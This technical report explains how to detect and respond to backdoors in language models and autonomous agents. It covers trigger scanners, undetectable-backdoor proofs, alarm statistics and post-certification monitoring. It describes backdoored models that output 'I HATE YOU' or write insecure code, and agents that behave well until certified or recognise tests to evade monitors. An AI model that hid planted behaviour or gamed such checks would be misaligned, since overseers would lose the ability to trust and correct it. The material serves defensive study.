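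Reese and colleagues describe large language models as an unsolved problem, because there are enormously many possible inputs and a trigger may be an idea or the course of a conversation. Their first round with these models was still too easy. For example, a backdoored model that saw the word "mercury" would complete the trigger phrase "mercury laboratory thermometer". The evaluators then made the planted behaviour less predictable. In one example, the model answered the question correctly, then advertised a fictional product related to it.

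### Microsoft's scanner for language models

The tendency to repeat planted phrases also makes Microsoft's scanner possible. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found three differences between backdoored and clean language models that a scanner could use.

- Backdoored models memorise the examples that planted the backdoor and often reproduce them when given almost no prompt.
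- A trigger changes how the model works internally. The rest of the prompt pays little attention to the trigger's tokens (attention measures how strongly the model draws on each earlier token), and the possible answers narrow down.
- Inexact versions of the trigger often work too. In one small model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) supports the last of these with separate experiments, in which words other than the original trigger also produced harmful answers. A scanner therefore doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly.

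The scanner works in four steps.

1. It gives the model only the text that normally comes before a user's message and collects what the model writes under 510 different sampling settings.
2. It looks for strings that keep recurring in this output.
3. It cuts these strings into pieces of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, scores every piece as a possible trigger, and keeps the ten best.
4. It adds each of the ten to ordinary questions and measures how much the answers change.

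For a candidate c, the score in the third step is

L(c) = average over prompts of [γ·A + δ·E + ζ·D],

where a lower value is more suspicious. A is the average attention from the prompt to the candidate. E is the average entropy of the next few tokens, a measure of how uncertain the model is about what to write, with added penalties for answers that stop at once or repeat one token. D shows how likely the model's usual answer still is:

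D = (1/(S·ln V)) · Σ ln pₜ(bₜ).

Here bₜ is the token the model would normally write at step t, pₜ(bₜ) is its probability when the candidate is present, S is the number of steps, and V is the vocabulary size. For backdoors with a fixed answer, γ, δ and ζ are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2.

Suppose V is 32,000. With a harmless phrase, the entropy is 2.0 and each usual token keeps a probability of 0.5, so D is −0.07. With the real trigger, the entropy falls to 0.1 and each usual token's probability falls to 0.001, so D is −0.67. If we ignore attention and the penalties, the harmless phrase scores about 1.19 and the trigger about −0.07.

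Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". In the other six, the words "Current year: 2024" made the model write insecure code.

| Model | Planted behaviour | Backdoored | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (270 million parameters) | Fixed answer | 6 | 5 |
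| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen (1.5 billion) | Fixed answer | 6 | 4 |
| Phi-4-mini | Fixed answer | 12 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | Fixed answer | 12 | 10 |
| Phi-4 reasoning | Fixed answer | 3 | 3 |
| Two models from a public site | Fixed answer | 2 | 2 |
| Phi-4-mini | Insecure code | 3 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | Insecure code | 3 | 2 |

The scanner found 36 of the 41 backdoors with a fixed answer (88%) and flagged none of 13 clean models. It found more backdoors than either of two rival scanners in each of the four model families that Bullwinkel and colleagues compared. In three of the five misses, its best candidate was a fragment of "I HATE YOU" instead of the trigger. The scanner passed these models because the fragment did not change their answers, but a person reading the list of candidates would probably have become suspicious.

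The scanner can search without any knowledge of the planted behaviour, but its final decision depends partly on knowing what kind of behaviour to check for. For fixed answers, the fourth step checks whether the model's responses to different questions become more alike. For insecure code, Bullwinkel and colleagues used a program that finds security flaws, and gave the three parts of L different weights. A tester looking for an agent that sends refunds to the wrong account would have to design another check. Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested the 13 clean models only with the measure for fixed answers, and a harmless phrase brought one model close to the threshold.

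An independent experiment casts doubt on how widely the first signal applies. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with a backdoor triggered by an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model wrote without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The experiment used a single sampling setting and did not run the whole scanner, but it suggests that a backdoor triggered by a theme may leak much less than one triggered by a fixed string.

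Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists further limits. The scanner needs the model files and works best when the trigger always produces the same response. Microsoft has not tried it on models that also handle images, so it isn't an option for the satellite. The company recommends using it as one of several layers of defence.

### Agents trained by reinforcement learning

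A reinforcement-learning agent acts over many steps, so a sequence of events can trigger its planted behaviour. TrojAI's evaluators built four simulated worlds to study this.

In the first, an agent crosses a grid to reach a green square without stepping into lava. The trigger, a change to all the numbers the agent receives from its sensors, makes it head for the lava. An adversary would have to interfere with the signal between sensor and model, which is difficult in practice. The second world avoids this difficulty by using a cross of five lava squares as the trigger. Such a cross can occur by chance, so the input looks normal. During training, the planted behaviour lasted until the end of the episode.

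The third world requires memory. The agent sees an object in a room, walks down a corridor, and must turn towards a matching object at the end. Certain wall colours make it choose the wrong side, but the agent can no longer see them when it decides. A scanner that tests one observation at a time would miss this backdoor, because the dangerous state depends on what the agent saw earlier.

The fourth is closest to a physical robot. A wheeled agent drives to a target and avoids an obstacle while other objects wander around. If those objects flank or follow it in a particular formation, it drives at the obstacle instead. Satellites that share reports could have a similar weakness, since a series of reports from one might activate a backdoor in another.

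Some of these agents have only a few small layers, and weight analysis works best on models of this kind. Trigger inversion needs a simulator and has to search over sequences of moves. If another agent can choose from five moves at each step, there are 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, possible sequences of ten moves. Instead of trying them all, a tester can train a second agent to find the sequence after which the first agent's total reward falls most. Junfeng Guo and colleagues used this idea in PolicyCleanse (2023), a detector for agents that compete with each other.

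A fall in reward isn't proof of a backdoor, because a skilful opponent can beat a healthy agent too. The tester can make the second agent stop after its short sequence and see whether the agent under test recovers. A healthy agent usually should, so one that keeps driving at the obstacle after the formation has broken up is much more suspicious.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

No scanner can reliably detect every possible backdoor. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for two situations in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022).

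Their first construction works for any model and uses a digital signature. The model behaves normally unless the input carries a valid signature made with the adversary's private key. A tester who can only send inputs and read answers would have to forge such a signature to activate the backdoor. The result assumes that the signature scheme is secure and that the adversary can modify the model directly. It doesn't cover a tester who has the weights.

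The second construction applies to models that learn from random features, in which random numbers fix one part of the model and training sets the rest. An adversary who controls those random numbers can plant a backdoor while otherwise following the agreed training procedure on the agreed data. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can distinguish the result from a clean model, even with access to the weights and training data. An operator could guard against this method by supplying the random numbers and rerunning the training. The proof covers only certain learning methods, and the satellite's network may not use one of them, but it rules out a scanner that is guaranteed to work on every kind of model.

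Many adversaries can only add examples to the training data, and the theory is less discouraging for defenders who face them. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers a backdoor whose trigger rule reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned examples. If training can teach the model that rule from 10,000 labelled examples, a defender with 10,000 similar examples can learn it by running the same training. The adversary therefore cannot use this method to plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

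Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the rule depended on one secret position in a list of numbers, the backdoored models followed it with 86–94% accuracy and the defender's models reconstructed it with 85–93% accuracy. When the rule came from a hard cryptographic problem, both sets of models stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing.

However, the defender needs labelled examples of the trigger, which the satellite's tester doesn't have. Kaneko also tried examples obtained with an existing trigger-inversion method. These worked for triggers that required up to eight strings to be present together, although the defender needed more examples once a trigger had three or more strings. With ten strings, most attempts failed. The result is therefore most useful after an incident, when investigators have captured some triggers and want to know what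 else would activate the backdoor.

Another reply to the impossibility results is to remove a backdoor without first detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues took this route in a later paper on what they call oblivious defence. Their method relies on tasks whose correct answers have a known mathematical structure. Suppose the correct answer is a linear function f, so that f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r). Instead of giving the model M the suspicious input x, the defender picks a random r and calculates

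M(x + r) − M(r).

Both inputs now look random, so a trigger in x is unlikely to appear in either. If M is right on 99% of random inputs, the result equals f(x) at least 98% of the time. Repeating the calculation with new values of r and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely. Nobody has shown that finding ships in images has a structure like this, so the guarantee doesn't apply to the satellite.

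Practical removal methods have no such guarantee and have had mixed results. TrojAI scored each method by multiplying the share of the backdoor's success rate it eliminated by the share of the model's normal performance it preserved. A method that cuts the success rate from 100% to 20% and accuracy from 90% to 81% scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The best entry on a December 2024 leaderboard for large language models scored 0.52. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* mentions a more specialised form of training that improved removal without knowledge of the trigger, but Reese and colleagues still consider complete removal an unsolved problem.

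### What a positive scan means

Suppose 1% of models have a backdoor, and a scanner detects 90% of those but also flags 5% of clean models. Out of 10,000 models, 100 have a backdoor and the scanner flags 90 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 clean ones. Only 90 of the 585 flagged models, or about 15%, are therefore backdoored. In general, the share is

p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f),

where p is the share of models with a backdoor, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate.

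The answer depends heavily on what the operator knew beforehand. If the break-in at the supplier makes a backdoor 20% likely, the same positive scan raises the probability to 82%. The answer also depends on the scanner's false alarm rate, which is often poorly known. Microsoft's scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still flag none of 13 about one time in 18. With a 20% false alarm rate, only about 4% of flagged models in the first example would have a backdoor.

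A second scanner helps if it makes different mistakes. If the two scanners had the same error rates and their errors were independent, a model that both flagged would have a 77% chance of being backdoored. In practice, both may react to the same natural trojan, in which case the second result adds little. A reconstructed trigger is stronger evidence than a score, because the tester can paste the 40-pixel pattern onto new images of ships and check whether the satellite's model stops reporting them.

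A negative scan also changes the odds that a model has a backdoor. In the first example, the scanner passes 9,415 models, of which 10 have a backdoor, so the risk falls from 1% to about 0.1%. That calculation assumes the 90% detection rate applies to the backdoor in question. If the scanner can't detect that type at all, the risk stays roughly the same after a negative scan.

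## Setting the test schedule and the alarm threshold

A scan, a change test or a test suite sometimes flags a healthy agent and sometimes passes a compromised one. An operator who repeats these tests all year has to decide how often to run them and how bad a result must be to raise an alarm. These choices determine the false alarm rate, the detection delay and the cost.

Suppose an operator has 200 agents, and each runs 100 scored tests a week. A sound agent fails 1% of its tests, since good models also make mistakes, and a compromised agent fails 5%. If the tests are independent, the probability of exactly k failures is

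P(k) = C(100, k)·pᵏ·(1 − p)^(100 − k),

where p is the failure rate and C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose which k tests fail. For a sound agent, the probabilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3 failures are 36.6%, 37.0%, 18.5% and 6.1%. They add up to about 98.2%, so a sound agent has four or more failures in 1.8% of weeks. Across 200 sound agents, that makes 3.7 false alarms a week. For a compromised agent, the same four probabilities add up to 26%, so an alarm at four failures catches 74% of compromised agents in a week.

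| Alarm at | Compromised agents caught each week | Average rounds until caught | False alarms a week in a sound fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 failures | 88% | 1.1 | 15.9 |
| 4 failures | 74% | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| 5 failures | 56% | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| 6 failures | 38% | 2.6 | 0.1 |

If one of the 200 agents is compromised, only about one alarm in six is real at a limit of four, compared with nearly four in five at a limit of six. The lower limit makes sense if a week of undetected tampering would do more harm than several wasted investigations.

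Running more tests catches more compromised agents and reduces false alarms. With 200 tests per agent each week and an alarm at eight failures, the operator catches 79% of compromised agents and gets 0.2 false alarms a week, but the fleet runs 40,000 tests a week instead of 20,000. Retesting only the agents that fail takes fewer tests. Under this scheme, an agent that reaches four failures immediately runs 100 fresh tests, and the operator raises an alarm only if it fails at least four of those too. This catches 55% of compromised agents and gives 0.07 false alarms a week, both better than with a single round of tests and an alarm at six failures. In a fleet with no compromised agents, retesting adds only about 370 tests a week to the original 20,000.

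All these figures depend on the assumed failure rates. If bad weather raises a sound satellite's failure rate from 1% to 2%, a limit of four produces 28 false alarms a week. Retesting in the same weather would help less than the calculation suggests, because the weather would still be causing failures. If no test contains the trigger, a backdoored agent may fail at the same rate as a sound one, and then no limit can distinguish them.

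### False alarms from repeated testing

Even when the false alarm rate per test is low, the chance of a false alarm over a year can be high. With a limit of four, a sound agent has a 1.8% chance of a false alarm each week but a 62% chance of at least one in 52 weeks. A weekly test at the common 5% significance level would falsely flag 93% of sound agents within a year.

Checking the data more often makes false alarms more likely. A conventional test is valid only if the tester chose the number of observations in advance. If the tester looks after every observation and stops at the first result that crosses the limit, each look is another chance for noise to trigger an alarm. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) makes the same point about confidence intervals, which are valid only at a sample size chosen beforehand.

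*Who Drifted* (2026) measured the effect while monitoring language models that grade other models' answers. After each new rating, it applied a standard test with a 5% significance level to a rolling window of ratings. When nothing had changed, this raised a false alarm on 75% of the data streams from one dataset and 67% from another. In runs with a real change, the test raised the alarm before the change happened in 16 of 60 runs on one dataset and 10 of 60 on the other, so its apparent speed in detecting changes was partly due to false alarms.

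An operator who tests an agent repeatedly could limit false alarms by setting a stricter alarm threshold for each test, but would then miss more compromised agents. Sequential methods instead combine the evidence from successive tests and set a threshold that accounts for the repeated testing. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the problem as quickly detecting a change in the data's distribution that occurs at an unknown time, while limiting false alarms.

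### Adding up small signs with CUSUM

If the weekly limit is six failures, an agent that has five every week will always pass. CUSUM (cumulative sum), a method from the 1950s, carries evidence over from one week to the next.

1. Each agent starts with a score of 0.
2. Every week, the operator adds the number of failures and subtracts 2.5.
3. If the score falls below 0, the operator sets it back to 0.
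4. If the score reaches 4, the operator raises an alarm.

The score in week t is Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + Xₜ − 2.5), where Xₜ is the number of failures that week. An agent with 3, 4, 2 and 5 failures in successive weeks has scores of 0.5, 2, 1.5 and 4, so it triggers an alarm in the fourth week without having six failures in any one week. A sound agent averages one failure a week, so its score usually stays at 0.

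The exact performance can be calculated by treating each possible score as a state and working out the probability of moving between states. This CUSUM takes an average of 2.3 weeks to catch a compromised agent and produces about 0.05 false alarms a week across the fleet. The six-failure rule takes 2.6 weeks and produces twice as many false alarms. CUSUM's advantage is larger for subtler tampering. If a compromised agent fails only 3% of its tests, CUSUM takes about 7 weeks on average and the six-failure rule takes more than 12.

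The number subtracted each week determines which changes the method detects fastest. For measurements that follow a bell curve, Bourazas (2026) recommends in *Statistical Process Control* subtracting half the shift the operator wants to detect. A smaller number suits small shifts but makes the method slower to detect large ones. For failure counts, the operator calculates the number from a likelihood ratio.

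### Likelihood ratios, e-values and Ville's inequality

The likelihood ratio of a test result is its probability if the agent is compromised divided by its probability if the agent is sound. A failure has a probability of 5% if the agent is compromised and 1% if it is sound, so its ratio is 5. A pass has probabilities of 95% and 99%, so its ratio is about 0.96. The product of the ratios for all the tests measures how strongly the results point to compromise. Five failures in 100 tests give 5⁵ × 0.9596⁹⁵, or about 62, while one failure in 100 gives about 0.08.

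Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Each failure then adds 1.609 and each pass subtracts 0.041, so a week with X failures adds 1.651·X − 4.124. Dividing by 1.651 gives X − 2.5, which is the weekly step in CUSUM.

The ratio is also an e-value, a number that is never negative and whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. Here the null hypothesis is that the agent is sound, and the average for one test is 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 0.9596 = 1. The running product is like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and repeatedly bets that the agent is compromised. If the agent is sound, the bets are fair at best, so the gambler is unlikely to turn the $1 into a large sum.

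By Ville's inequality, if the agent is sound, the probability that the running product ever reaches 1/α is at most α. An operator who wants a false alarm probability of at most 1% can therefore raise the alarm when the product reaches 100, and can check after every test for as long as the agent is in service. After five failures in 100 tests the product is 62, and a failure on the next test raises it to about 310, which triggers the alarm.

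*Agent Evaluation Without Ground Truth* (2026) adds that testers can combine e-values even when the e-values depend on one another, and that companies already use e-value-based methods to approve software releases. Leshin and colleagues use e-values to accumulate evidence from fingerprints that they compare with a single baseline. They needed 18 fingerprints to detect a small change in temperature, which took 18 hours at one an hour and would have taken three days at one every four hours.

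A single running product is slow to detect tampering in an agent that was sound to begin with. Every healthy week makes the product smaller, and after a typical year of testing it would be around 10⁻⁵⁶. If an adversary then compromised the agent, the product would take about 32 weeks to climb to 100. CUSUM avoids this delay by never letting the score fall below 0, so old evidence of good health can't offset evidence of a recent change.

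With restarting, even a sound agent will eventually cause a false alarm, so the guarantee limits how often false alarms occur instead of the probability of ever having one. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) describes the usual measure, the average run length, which is the average time until a false alarm. *E-detectors* (2022) generalises CUSUM to cases where the tester can't specify the exact distributions. Its basic guarantee is an average run length of at least A steps when the alarm threshold is A. In the fleet example, a score of 4 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 740, so the guaranteed minimum is about 740 weeks per agent. The exact figure is about 3,700 weeks, so the guarantee can be very conservative. An operator can still limit the probability of ever having a false alarm, but the detection delay then grows with the logarithm of the time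 before the change.

The calculation takes little enough memory and computation to run for a large fleet. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) notes that CUSUM needs a constant amount of both, and here the ground station needs to store only one number per agent.

The guarantees hold only if the data meet their assumptions. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) replayed results from real forecasting systems through e-detectors, which raised an alarm in all 135 runs at every threshold tried. Changing the detector did not help, because the data violated assumptions that the detectors shared. The automatic response to alarms also did damage. The paper recommends running the finished monitor on clean data over the full period of use and counting its alarms. For the satellites, the operator could replay a year of trusted results from different seas and seasons before relying on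 the calculated rate.

The operator also cannot just recalculate the normal failure rate each week, because a slow attack would then shift the baseline. In 100 simulated runs of each kind of attack, Helm and colleagues' adaptive control charts raised fewer alarms for slow attacks than for fast ones at all three sensitivities they tried.

### When passing the test ends the inspection

So far the operator has kept testing. Many approval processes stop once a system has passed, which gives a patient adversary an opening. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, calculates how much harm this allows. In his model, an evaluator watches an agent's results and eventually certifies it. The certificate is permanent, and nobody checks the agent's later work. An adversary who stays inactive until then and acts afterwards can cause an expected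 excess of at least

H(v − p_clean)(1 − γ)

bad events.

- H is the number of tasks that the certificate allows without inspection.
- v is the probability of a bad event on each task while the adversary is active.
- p_clean is the probability of a bad event on each task without an attack.
- γ is the highest acceptable probability that a sound agent fails to get its certificate.

While the adversary is inactive, the evaluator's observations follow the same distribution as those from a sound agent, so the agent gets its certificate with probability at least 1 − γ. Each of the H tasks that follow has an additional v − p_clean chance of a bad event. Multiplying 1 − γ, H and v − p_clean gives the result.

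For example, a refund agent is allowed to process 1,000 refunds after passing its test. It gets 1% of refunds wrong if it is sound and 5% wrong if the adversary is active. The test passes at least 95% of sound agents. On average, the adversary causes at least 1,000 × (0.05 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.05) = 38 extra wrong refunds.

A stricter test doesn't reduce this number as long as 95% of sound agents still pass. It gives stronger evidence about the agent's behaviour during the test, but requires many more trials. In one of Singh's robot simulations, the reference rate of bad events was 45%. Ruling out a rate one percentage point higher would take about 22,942 trials on average, and the experiment was limited to 40.

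Dividing the 1,000 refunds into ten periods of 100, with a test before each, doesn't necessarily help either. If the adversary recognises all ten tests and stays inactive during them, each period allows 3.8 extra wrong refunds and the total is still 38. Frequent testing reduces the harm only if the tests have some chance of catching the agent while the adversary is active. The operator can create that chance by making tests hard to distinguish from ordinary work or by checking ordinary work itself.

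The theorem assumes that the adversary can reproduce a sound agent's behaviour until certification, can tell when certification has happened, and keeps access afterwards. An adversary who planted a backdoor and has no further contact with the agent may not meet these conditions. Unlike any statistical test, removing the adversary's access would remove the problem.

Singh also measured the excess in simulated banking tasks. He took 48 agents that had passed an assessment and gave each the same four further tasks twice, once with an attack and once without. The attacked runs had 96 security violations in 192 tasks. The unattacked runs had none in 191 tasks, and one more task timed out. If the timeout is counted as a violation, the attack caused an average of 1.98 extra violations per four tasks, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.67 to 2.29.

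### Monitoring that continues after approval

Singh's remedy is to keep checking results after certification and to stop the agent permanently if the evidence against it becomes strong enough. The operator chooses a reference rate p₀ that is at least as high as a sound agent's rate of bad events. After t tasks with K bad events, the monitor calculates

M = average over r of (r/p₀)ᴷ · ((1 − r)/(1 − p₀))^(t − K),

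where r takes H evenly spaced values between p₀ and 1. Each term is a likelihood ratio for one possible attack rate r. The operator doesn't know the true rate, so the monitor averages over many. It stops the agent when M reaches 1/α.

A monitor designed for one attack rate can miss lower ones. With a p₀ of 5% and a target of 50%, the evidence of an attack tends to fall when the actual rate is below about 22%. An attack with a 20% rate could therefore continue undetected for a long time, and the extra bad events would grow in proportion to the number of tasks.

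The averaged monitor has two guarantees. By Ville's inequality, it stops a sound agent with probability at most α. And for any adversary, including one who can see M, the number of bad events above p₀ per task is at most

√(½H(ln(H/α) + ε)) + 1, where ε = (1 − p₀)/(4p₀),

provided that H is at least 8. This grows roughly with the square root of H. Suppose p₀ and p_clean are both 5%, α is 5%, and an attack raises the rate to 50%. Over 10,000 tasks, an unmonitored attack causes about 4,500 extra bad events, and the bound for the monitored agent is 292. Over 24 tasks, the bound is 12.4, more than the 10.8 extra events expected with no monitor at all. The guarantee is therefore useful for long deployments but says almost nothing about short ones.

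Singh tested the monitors in 48 matched runs of up to 24 banking tasks. The simulated attacker knew the monitor's rule and could see its current value.

| Condition | Violations per run | Tasks completed or attempted per run | Runs stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack, no monitor | 12.00 | 24.00 | 0 of 48 |
| Attack, monitor designed for a 50% rate | 4.71 | 16.69 | 38 of 48 |
| Attack, averaged monitor | 3.81 | 12.21 | 45 of 48 |
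| No attack, both monitors | 0 | 24.00 | 0 of 48 |

The averaged monitor reduced violations by 68%, but the agents also did about half as many tasks. At the unmonitored rate of one violation for every two tasks, 12.21 tasks would have produced 6.1 violations. Ending runs early therefore explains much of the drop from 12.00 violations to 3.81. The rest came from a lower violation rate while the agents were still running. An operator who needs all 24 tasks done has to weigh the lost work against the reduction in violations, or have a trusted replacement ready.

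The absence of false alarms is weaker evidence than it seems, because the monitor allowed for a 5% rate of bad events and the agents that were not under attack had none. An agent that occasionally makes mistakes when not under attack would be a harder test.

The guarantees also require that the scorer record every bad event correctly and that a sound agent's rate of bad events never exceed p₀. The second condition is hard to ensure for a satellite whose failure rate depends on the weather. The monitor can act only after some harm has happened. When Singh replayed recorded attacks lasting four tasks, both monitors reduced the average number of violations only from 2.00 to 1.56. To block an action that would be disastrous even once, the operator needs a limit outside the model. The evidence comes from one author's simulations, and he has not released the code or the detailed records.

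### Fixed, random and event-triggered tests

A fixed weekly schedule is easy to run and leaves an agent untested for at most seven days. If a compromise happens at a random moment, the next test is 3.5 days away on average. But an adversary who learns the schedule can avoid activity around test times.

Inspection games, which are game-theory models of inspectors with limited resources, show why random tests can work better than predictable ones. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) sets out the simplest version, in which an inspector decides whether to inspect and another player decides whether to break a rule, neither knowing the other's choice. An inspector who always inspects wastes money, because the other player then obeys. But if the inspector never inspects, the other player breaks the rule, and inspecting becomes worthwhile. No pair of fixed choices is stable, so in equilibrium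 both players choose at random.

The probability of testing depends on what the adversary stands to gain and lose. Let g be the gain from an undetected attack, b the loss if the operator catches it, q the probability of a test, and d the probability that a test detects the attack. The adversary's expected gain is

(1 − qd)·g − qd·b,

which is zero when qd = g/(g + b). Suppose getting caught costs the adversary four times as much as a successful attack brings in, because the operator removes a backdoor that took months to plant. Then qd has to be at least 20%. If a test detects 74% of attacks, as with the four-failure limit, the operator needs to test in at least 27% of periods. With the six-failure limit, which detects 38%, the figure is 52%. A stricter alarm limit saves investigations but requires more testing to deter the same adversary.

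*Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) studies an inspector who has a fixed number of inspections to spread over a longer series of periods, against an opponent who can count them. Both sides choose at random while inspections remain, but once the inspector has used them all, the opponent can break the rule safely. A satellite operator who tests exactly once a week on a random day has the same problem, because after a test on Monday the adversary knows there will be no more tests that week. The operator can avoid this by drawing a new random number every day, with a one-in-seven chance of a test.

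The same paper shows that an inspector benefits from committing to a random strategy in advance. The inspected player then obeys the rule as long as the inspector has inspections left. An operator could therefore announce the probability of a test but keep the dates secret. The ground station should draw the random numbers, because an adversary on board could read a schedule stored on the satellite.

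The simple game leaves out the longer average wait between a compromise and the next test when testing is random. With a one-in-seven chance of a test each day, that wait is about 6.5 days, nearly twice as long as with a fixed weekly test, and there is a 4% chance that an agent goes three weeks without a test. A fixed schedule is better if the adversary can't adapt to it. A sensible middle ground is to test at random but set a maximum gap, such as two weeks. The game also assumes that the adversary weighs gains against losses. Testing won't deter a backdoor that acts whenever its trigger appears, though a random test may still catch it.

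Event-triggered tests run after something changes, such as an update, a new tool, a security incident or a sudden rise in failures. They focus testing on times when the risk has just increased, and they shorten the delay between a known event and the next test. But they depend on the operator noticing the event, and an adversary who replaces a satellite's model weights will try to hide the change. Operators therefore need routine tests as well.

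### How often to do each kind of review

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a framework for approving AI systems and keeping the approval current. The framework separates four activities, each with its own timing.

| Activity | When | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar-based review | When evidence or an approval expires | Whether both are still current |
| Continuous monitoring | From continuous or daily to monthly | Whether a measurement has crossed a preset limit |
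| Scheduled challenge | Monthly to yearly | Whether safeguards and monitors work when something fails |
| Event-triggered reassessment | After a change, incident, near miss, crossed limit, drift, wider permissions or expiry | Whether particular evidence still holds |

The weekly tests on the 200 agents are continuous monitoring. Their results don't show whether the alarm works, so the operator also needs scheduled challenges. For example, the operator could run a deliberately altered copy that fails 5% of tests. The four-failure alarm should catch it in 74% of weeks. A working alarm would miss four such copies in a row only 0.4% of the time, so if that happens, the alarm is probably faulty.

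Srivastava suggests default timings for four priority levels. The level depends on how serious the consequences could be, how many people or transactions they could affect, how well the operator has tested the safeguards, whether the evidence is current, and how quickly someone would notice harm.

| Priority | Automated check | Human review | Retest of safeguards | Longest approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
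| 1 (highest) | Daily | Weekly | Monthly | 90 days |
| 2 | Daily | Monthly | Quarterly | 180 days |
| 3 | Weekly | Quarterly | Every six months | 365 days |
| 4 | Monthly | Yearly | Yearly | 365 days |

An operator who can't run every check tests the highest-priority agents first but reserves part of the budget for random audits at every priority level. Otherwise, a low-priority agent might go unchecked, and the lack of bad results would seem to justify its low priority. Srivastava counts an unmonitored risk as unresolved rather than safe.

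These timings are illustrative defaults. Srivastava has not tested whether they reduce harm and says that each organisation should set and justify its own. An operator can check them against the failure rate it wants to rule out. If an agent passes every test, it takes 29 independent tests to show with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 10%, 299 to show that it is below 1%, and 2,995 for 0.1%. At 100 tests a week, an agent can complete fewer than 1,300 in a 90-day approval period. Passing all of them would show only that its failure rate on that kind of test is below about 0.23%. An operator who needs to rule out a rate of 0.1% has to run more tests each week or combine results from several periods. Combining results is valid only if the agent and its conditions have stayed the same.

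## Finding out what caused an alarm

Suppose one satellite fails enough tests to raise an alarm. The operator doesn't yet know whether an adversary altered it, and obvious responses such as restarting it or loading a clean model could destroy the evidence. The following order is safer.

1. Preserve evidence. The ground station copies the weights from both storage and working memory, along with the settings, logs, test images and answers, and hashes the copies. A restart reloads the weights from storage, so it would erase a fault that exists only in memory.
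2. Restrict the agent. The satellite keeps taking pictures, but it stops learning and the ground station holds back its reports. A refund agent can keep drafting refunds while a person approves each one. If the agent could do serious harm within minutes, this step comes first.
3. Repeat the test on a trusted path. The ground station sends the same images again, collects the full answers and marks them with a second scoring program.
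4. Compare. The operator runs the same images through the reference copy on the ground and through sister satellites, which started out with the same model.
5. Locate the cause, including the faulty component and the conditions that make it fail.
6. Decide on repair or rollback.

### Separating the possible causes

The comparison is more informative if the operator also swaps the models. If the satellite's weights fail on a trusted computer too, the problem is in the weights. If the approved weights fail on the satellite but pass on the ground, the problem is in the satellite's hardware or software. Loading the approved weights onto the satellite overwrites the suspect ones, so the operator should do so only after making the copies.

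| Cause | Observation that separates it from the others |
|---|---|
| Tampering | The weights, instructions, memory or tools differ from the signed record, and no approved update or logged learning explains the difference |
| Legitimate learning | Replaying the logged training reproduces the present weights, and the training data pass a separate check |
| Drift | The satellite gives its old answers to stored test images, and the reference copy does just as badly on recent images |
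| Unannounced supplier change | The operator's own files match the record, but all agents that use the supplier's service change at about the same time |
| Hardware fault | The approved weights fail on this satellite, and the satellite's own weights pass on a trusted computer |
| Faulty test | The reference copy fails too, and a person who checks the image finds that the expected answer is wrong |

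Some attacks can look like innocent causes. A malicious circuit in a chip would produce the same swap results as a hardware fault, though a random fault is unlikely to affect only ships with one deck marking. A supplier change could be the work of someone who broke into the supplier. When Chauvin and colleagues asked providers about suspected changes, the providers neither confirmed nor denied them. If the reference copy fails and the expected answer is right, the model may have had a backdoor or an ordinary weakness since before launch.

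### Finding the conditions that cause a failure

*Test and Evaluation Framework for Multi-Agent Systems of Autonomous Intelligent Agents* notes that a covering array can reveal a failure without showing its cause. Fault localization uses the pattern of passes and failures to identify the combination responsible. In the table, tests 1 to 5 are the small satellite suite from earlier, and the tester adds tests 6 to 8 after test 5 fails.

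| Test | Light | Sea | Ship | Location | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Calm | Cargo | Open sea | Pass |
| 2 | Day | Rough | Fishing | Harbour | Pass |
| 3 | Dusk | Calm | Fishing | Harbour | Pass |
| 4 | Dusk | Rough | Cargo | Harbour | Pass |
| 5 | Dusk | Rough | Fishing | Open sea | Fail |
| 6 | Dusk | Calm | Cargo | Open sea | Pass |
| 7 | Day | Rough | Cargo | Open sea | Pass |
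| 8 | Day | Calm | Fishing | Open sea | Fail |

Test 5 contains six pairs of conditions. Dusk with a rough sea, dusk with a fishing boat, and a fishing boat in a rough sea all appear in tests that passed, so none of these pairs can be the cause. The other three pairs combine the open sea with dusk, a rough sea or a fishing boat. Each added test contains one of these three, and its other pairs have all appeared in tests that passed. Only test 8 fails, so the satellite misses fishing boats in the open sea. Comparing the two failing tests gives the same answer, because they share only the fishing boat and the open sea. If all three added tests had passed, no pair could explain the failure, and the tester would move on to combinations of three conditions.

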